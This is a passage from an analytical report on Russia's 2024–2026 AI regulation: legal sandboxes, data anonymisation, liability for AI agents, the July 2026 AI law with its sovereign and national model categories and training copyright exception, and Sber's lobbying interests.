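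Any proposals that the AI Alliance made at the president's request cannot be treated as Sber's opinion, because the Alliance's other members may hold different data and want different things.

### Results and objections

By spring 2025 Russia had 16 federal experimental legal regimes. According to Buryaga and colleagues, 13 of them concerned unmanned vehicles. At least one of the others was in health, and it lets participants collect and process data on people's diagnoses for a project called Personal Health Assistant. The government's list of eligible technologies is far broader, with about 50 subtypes, including language models and speech recognition.

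This record supports the claim that sandboxes help when a specific rule bars a machine from the road. It offers little support for using them as a general method of regulating AI, because Russia has hardly tried them outside transport. Language models and automated credit decisions, the kinds of AI in which Sber has most at stake, are largely missing from the record.

Scholars have also evaluated the design of the sandboxes more than their effects. Buryaga and colleagues want more sandboxes, and Neznamov and colleagues treat them as an established part of the Russian system. Neither article compares accident rates, costs or services before and after an experiment. In *Experimental Legal Framework of Artificial Intelligence in Russia (the Example of Moscow)*, Belikova accepts that an economy built on data needs new rules on personal data, but finds that shortcomings in the Moscow rules and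 citizens' "concerns and prejudices" cancelled out much of the benefit.

Some of those concerns are well founded. Even after names are removed from a record, someone may be able to identify a person by matching the remaining details with another source. Olifirenko, a master's student who also works in data protection, argues that AI training is also a danger because a trained model may let someone reconstruct the features of a person in its training data, even if the dataset met the rules. Russian law has no category for such a model.

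In response, draft government requirements from early 2025 would permit only approved methods of anonymisation. Holders would have to store identifying information separately, encrypt it, and show that nobody could reverse the anonymisation, even by combining the data with outside sources. These are serious safeguards, and keeping users inside a state system should make leaks less likely, but the measures apply mainly to the data. Olifirenko also wants officials to test each trained model before anyone uses it, and to limit the purposes for which developers may train on such data.

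Gaaze's objection is political, so technical safeguards would not satisfy him. Writing before the Moscow AI law existed, he argued that neither Sberbank nor the Kremlin should get access to AI experiments without a broad public debate. People had not had a chance to decide who could use their data, whether they should share in the benefits, or whether companies should publish what they learned. The federal law partly addresses this by requiring a public register of experiments and online publication of proposals, except for confidential information. The public can learn about particular experiments, but these requirements give people no say in the broader terms for using their data.

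The reporting rules also have a weakness, because the assessment starts from participants' reports on themselves and a business organisation helps judge the results. The regulator's participation and the public discussion provide a check, and amendments in 2024 added a procedure for investigating cases of harm. However, a company that hopes to make its exemption permanent still has a reason to report success.

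The small number of participants is easier to defend. Limiting an experiment to a few companies limits the harm if something goes wrong, and others may apply to join an existing regime under the conditions in its programme. But a small group may be unrepresentative. Large companies such as Yandex, KAMAZ, Magnit and X5 are prominent in the driverless regimes, and they can afford the lawyers and risk assessments that an application requires.

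Applicants also gain influence over the rules because they write the first drafts of their own programmes. If an experiment goes well, parts of that draft may become law for the whole industry. The law promises equal treatment of applicants, and officials can demand changes before they approve a programme. Even so, the general rules may fit another company's technology better than a smaller competitor's.

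## Liability, copyright and the 2026 AI law

In July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Vedyakhin said that almost anyone could now build an AI agent, a program that carries out a task instead of only advising a person. He said "fear of responsibility" and the lack of adequate rules were holding companies back. Neither codes nor sandboxes had filled that gap, and his remarks, reported in В городе N's *Александр Ведяхин: Сегодня создать ИИ-агента может практически любой* (2026), amount to a request for legislation.

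### Who pays when an AI system causes harm

Suppose a shop builds a customer adviser on another company's language model, and the adviser gives a customer wrong information that costs the customer money. The developer may have trained a faulty model, the shop may have set up the adviser carelessly, or the customer may have ignored a warning. An insurer will pay only if someone has bought a policy that covers the loss.

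An early version of the government's AI bill defined four roles (developer, operator, service owner and user) and gave each its own duties. According to the law firm KKMP, a company that connects to someone else's model, or adds its own prompts and filters to it, would be an operator. If it also opened the service to outside users, it would become a service owner as well. A company that creates its own model would be a developer.

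Sber would often have held several of these roles at once, because it develops GigaChat, offers it to the public, and uses AI in its own lending. The companies that build services on GigaChat would have been operators, so a rule that put most of the liability on operators would have moved costs from Sber to its business customers. It would not have reduced Sber's liability as a lender.

Vedyakhin did not say where he would draw the line. He wanted control systems, explainable decisions and legal rules to develop alongside the technology, and he described the next challenge as moving to AI that "makes the decision and answers for the result". This is incomplete as a legal proposal because software has no money to pay damages. The AI Code of Ethics keeps responsibility with people and companies. He probably meant that AI should be reliable, not that software should become a legal person.

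The AI Alliance calls its approach to AI agents "controlled autonomy". In the Alliance's *Alexander Vedyakhin* (2026), Vedyakhin says that agents should move into critical infrastructure only after developers have collected statistics on how reliably they handle routine tasks. That is a sensible rule for deciding when to use an agent, but it doesn't settle who pays if the statistics are misleading.

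Sber's own conduct complicates the claim that missing law is the obstacle. It automates loans to individuals, and at the end of 2025 it made its first corporate loan with no employee involved between application and decision. Vedyakhin cited lending as a task where a mistake costs many times more than in booking tickets. He also said that agents working without human control still account for only a few per cent of processes, and he blamed companies' risk management as well as legislation. Sber may be willing to automate lending because it bears the loss on a bad loan itself and can limit it, whereas when an agent acts for another company, the loss falls on someone who may sue.

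Russian law specifically addresses harm caused by AI only in sandboxes. Law No. 169-FZ of 2024 requires sandbox participants to carry liability insurance and provides for a commission to examine cases of harm. If a driverless truck in a sandbox injured someone, the insurance would make compensation more likely, and the commission could examine what went wrong. Automated lending does not need a sandbox, so a borrower harmed by a credit decision would normally have neither protection.

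The 2026 AI law does not extend this duty to the rest of the economy. According to ПРАЙМ's *В России с 1 сентября вступили в силу положения о регулировании ИИ* (2026), developers of the two favoured categories of Russian model may insure themselves against liability for harm but are not required to.

### From the March draft to the July law

The Ministry of Digital Development's much more ambitious March 2026 draft would have regulated the whole AI market and set out in detail how liability was divided among participants. www1.ru's *The Ministry of Digital Development has published a draft law* (2026) describes three categories of model. Sovereign and national models would have had to be created entirely in Russia by Russian citizens and companies, using data from Russian sources. Trusted models would have gone on a special register.

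After businesses objected, the government made its first concession on training data. By 21 May it had dropped the limits and would let developers train on any available dataset, according to National Capital's *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The change helped all Russian developers, including Sber, which would have had less text for training GigaChat under a Russian-only rule.

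The Presidential Council for the Codification and Enhancement of Civil Legislation, which advises on changes to the Civil Code, also objected to the draft, finding that parts of it contradicted the Code and undermined the foundations of copyright. *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Denuo, credits this criticism with removing the provisions on liability, trusted models and copyright in AI-made works, as well as a ban on cross-border AI services. If that is right, industry lobbying was not the only reason the liability rules were dropped.

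By 22 June the bill had shrunk to 13 articles on 13 pages, according to www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026). The Duma then took it through all three readings in two days, according to CNews's *Как в России будут регулировать искусственный интеллект* (2026), and passed it on 8 July. The Federation Council approved it on 17 July. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reports that the government published the signed law on 26 July.

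| | March draft | June rewrite | Law passed in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The AI market as a whole | Large models only | Large models only |
| Categories | Sovereign, national, trusted | Sovereign, national | Sovereign, national |
| Labels on AI-made content | Compulsory | Dropped | Optional for users; large platforms must make labelling possible |
| Liability | Divided among participants | Left for later | A general clause, with no division among participants |
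| Copyright | Rules on ownership of AI-made works | Left for later | An exception for training; a duty to inform users about ownership |
| Main start date | 1 September 2027 | Not given | 1 September 2026 |

Under the law, a "large" model must have at least a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a program learns during training. It must also be able to do many different tasks and serve as a base for other software. The law covers GigaChat, but Denuo concludes that it does not cover specialised machine learning and recommendation systems. It probably would not cover a program that only scores loan applications either, even if the program rejected many applicants.

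The law's duties are light even for the models it covers. Developers of sovereign and national models must take security measures, set operating rules and keep technical documentation (Pepeliaev Group, *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI*, 2026). Neither Pepeliaev Group's list of duties nor Denuo's includes a right to an explanation or to human review of a decision.

Labelling returned after June as an option. People who make audio or visual material with a large model may attach a warning. Sites where users post content must let them do so if the site can carry advertising aimed at Russian consumers and has more than 500,000 Russian users a day. Deceptive users can leave the label off, so the rule will hinder them less than it helps honest users.

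Two law firms and ПРАЙМ differ on when parts of the law take effect. Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, list the labelling rules and the government's powers as starting on 1 March 2027. Pepeliaev Group gives the same date for both, and also for the model categories and the developers' duties. ПРАЙМ, however, reported on 1 September 2026 that the government's powers and the definitions had taken effect that day.

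### Which requests succeeded

The Association of Russian Banks had asked the authorities to delay the law until 2028, but they refused, and it took effect a year earlier than the March draft had proposed. Lenders did get a long transition period for the restriction that could have cost them most. The government may limit certain uses to sovereign or national models, but until 1 September 2032 this limit will not apply to systems that contain large models created or operating by 1 March 2027, as long as the data stays in Russia. A bank that runs a foreign open model on its own servers in Russia would therefore have years to replace it.

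The law also suits the bankers who had wanted general concepts and support for Russian models instead of detailed restrictions. It does much less to address Vedyakhin's concerns about agents. On 20 July, he complained about missing rules, 12 days after the Duma had passed the law, which he credited the Alliance with helping to draft. Either the Alliance did not ask for rules on liability, or it asked and did not get them.

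More legislation may follow. On the day the law passed, the Duma's speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, said that deputies must return to its main provisions before the end of the year, according to the State Duma's *Принят закон о развитии технологий искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026). Vedomosti's *Аксаков предложил доработать принятый закон об ИИ* (2026) reports that Anatoly Aksakov, who chairs the financial markets committee, also thought the law needed more work. On 17 July, the law firm Firm.One still listed the March draft among the bills under preparation. But Grigorenko later said that no second package was under discussion, which makes an early return to liability less likely.

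Grigorenko had defended this gradual approach in the Federation Council with an argument similar to Sber's: "First the technology is born, then the rules." He was answering a senator who feared that the government's detailed regulations would create unnecessary barriers. Those regulations will determine much of the law's practical effect, including who receives support.

### Sovereign and national models

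Both categories are open only to Russian companies, and more than half of the company's votes must be controlled by the Russian state, a region, a municipality or Russian citizens with no other nationality. The company's model must process requests and store data in Russian data centres owned by Russian companies. It must also pass a check for compliance with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", but the government has yet to design this check.

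The developer of a sovereign model must control every stage of its development and be able to reproduce the whole process, including training and the model's initial numerical settings. A national model may contain foreign components, even another company's large model, if they carry an open licence. A Russian company could therefore adapt a Chinese model such as Qwen or DeepSeek and apply for national but not sovereign status.

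State-controlled Sber easily meets the ownership test, but it is less certain that GigaChat meets the other requirements. Goncharuk's *Совет Федерации одобрил базовый закон о поддержке развития ИИ* (2026), in the government newspaper Rossiiskaya Gazeta, reports that a ministry official, Roman Kuznetsov, gave GigaChat and YandexGPT as examples of the two categories. The most natural reading is that GigaChat is the sovereign model and YandexGPT the national one, but the word order also allows the reverse. An official's example does not confer the status, and the government still had to set the procedure for granting it.

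Vedyakhin makes a broader claim in AI Alliance's *Alexander Vedyakhin commented on the potential risks in the event of restrictions* (2026), saying that all the Alliance's members have built their language models "as a sovereign stack" from the beginning, independent of outside suppliers. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) contradicts this, reporting that almost all major Russian AI systems are based on foreign models. The requirement to reproduce the training process could settle the dispute for any model that applies for sovereign status, if inspectors actually test compliance.

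The status brings financial, property, guarantee and information support, according to Thotahewage and Tarasenko, and the government will decide the details. Developers can also get access to data in state information systems for training. If the government reserves a use for sovereign or national models, their developers gain a market that foreign rivals cannot enter. The explanatory note to the bill suggests starting such restrictions with state information systems.

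### Copyright in training and in outputs

Perhaps the most valuable advantage is a copyright exception for training. According to www1.ru, the June rewrite left copyright for later legislation, but the law that the Duma passed just over two weeks later includes the exception. A user of the Russian technology forum linux.org.ru quotes the clause, Article 10(2), in *Госдума России приняла закон* (2026). The clause allows a developer to analyse protected works and briefly copy them into computer memory to train a sovereign or national model. The developer must have obtained its copy lawfully, or the work must be publicly available with no technical barrier to analysing it.

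The exception requires no permission from the author, and Denuo assumes that it requires no payment either. It does not allow developers to bypass a paywall. The law on personal data still applies to any such data in the works, so a developer allowed to copy a public web page under copyright law may still lack the right to process the names on it.

Several points in the clause could end up in court:

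- A newspaper may put its articles online for free but forbid AI training in its terms. Goncharuk describes the exception as covering open material that rights holders have not restricted, which would protect the newspaper. The quoted clause mentions only technical restrictions, which a written notice is not.
- Developers often keep training data so that they can use it again. It is unclear how long they can store copies before the storage stops being short-term.
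- Officials can confirm a model's status only once there is a model to check, but its developer needs the exception during training. The clause does not explain what happens if the model is later refused.

Limiting the exception to favoured models is also unusual as copyright policy. *Copyright Borders in the Era of AI*, an article in a Russian law journal, argues that the Civil Code should allow free use of works for training neural networks. The reason for such an exception is that a program learning from a text does not replace it for readers, which is equally true when the developer is small and has no special status. Parliament instead used copyright to support industry, with authors and publishers paying for it rather than the state.

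The Federation Council approved the law, though Nikolai Zhuravlev, one of its deputy speakers, sided with the creators. He proposed returning to the subject at the next stage of regulation so that innovation would not infringe copyright or lower the quality of creative work.

It is unclear whether Sber or the Alliance asked for the exception. Gref's speech to the senators and Vedyakhin's interviews in Shanghai dealt with technological independence and agents, and the published accounts contain nothing on copyright. Sber would benefit if GigaChat obtained either status, but Yandex and any other successful applicant would too, so the benefit alone is poor evidence of who lobbied for the exception.

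The law leaves ownership of a model's output mostly to contracts. The March draft had tried to regulate copyright in AI-made works and had dropped originality as a condition for protection, which was one of the points that alarmed civil lawyers. The final law only requires providers of large models to tell users who owns the rights in the results and on what terms users may access, use and save them. Sber's terms of use therefore matter a great deal to someone who wants to sell a picture made with GigaChat. But these terms cannot create a copyright that the Civil Code does not recognise, so the user might own the picture under the contract and still be unable to stop others from copying it.

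### The Russian technology stack and its critics

Gref addressed the Federation Council on the day it approved the law, too late to shape the text, but his speech gave a reason for the sovereign category. According to the Federation Council, he warned about losing access to foreign models, said that models that are open today could become closed, and wanted Russia to build its own algorithms and applications too.

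This is a fair criticism of relying on national models alone. A company that has downloaded an open Chinese model can keep using it but may not get the next version. Vedyakhin, who was less worried, expected access to Chinese models to become "more regulated" but did not expect Russia to lose it completely. If he is right, the case for building everything in Russia is weaker, because a Russian company could keep adapting good foreign models at much lower cost.

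The main economic objection is that the law strengthens companies that are already large. Firm.One's *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026) warns that developers of large models could count as dominant under competition law, because newcomers need huge investment, computing power, energy and data. It rates the risk highest for sovereign and national models, given their state support and the uses the government may reserve for them. A dominant company may not impose discriminatory terms or refuse access to big data without good reason. Firm.One is warning its clients rather than criticising the law, but the same facts support the critics.

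Sber is unusually well placed under these rules. The state controls Sber, buys AI services, grants models sovereign or national status, and decides where only models with that status may operate. Developers of these models also gain the right to help write ethical rules and propose changes to state policy, both of which Sber has long done through the Alliance. A smaller company would first have to build or adapt a qualifying model.

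This objection can be partly answered. A newcomer can avoid most of the cost of training by starting from an open foreign model, and can rent space in a Russian data centre instead of building one. Alliance members also publish models that others can use, including T-Technologies' T-Lite (7 billion parameters) and T-Pro (32 billion). But these routes lead mostly to national rather than sovereign status. If the government reserves its most important contracts for sovereign models, very few companies will be able to compete for them.

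Companies that make other kinds of AI have a separate complaint. Senator Ivan Abramov asked whether models that recognise images or produce forecasts for industry and medicine would receive support. Grigorenko replied that the law focused on large models at this first stage, but that the support measures under discussion were general and aimed at Russian developers.

### Rules for agents

At AI Journey on 26 November 2026, Putin proposed extending the national AI strategy to 2036, which started another round of policymaking. The economy ministry has meanwhile proposed rules for transactions by AI agents, which directly concern the gap Vedyakhin described in July.

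The Russian stand in Shanghai presented GigaNetwork, a platform on which AI agents from different companies negotiate with one another, and Vedyakhin said that AI was already completing some purchases by itself. If a buyer's agent accepts a price that its owner would have refused, the law has to determine whether the contract binds the owner and, if so, whether the owner can recover the loss from the agent's developer or the platform. Sber could be on any side of such a dispute because it develops agents, uses them and lends to companies that trade through them.
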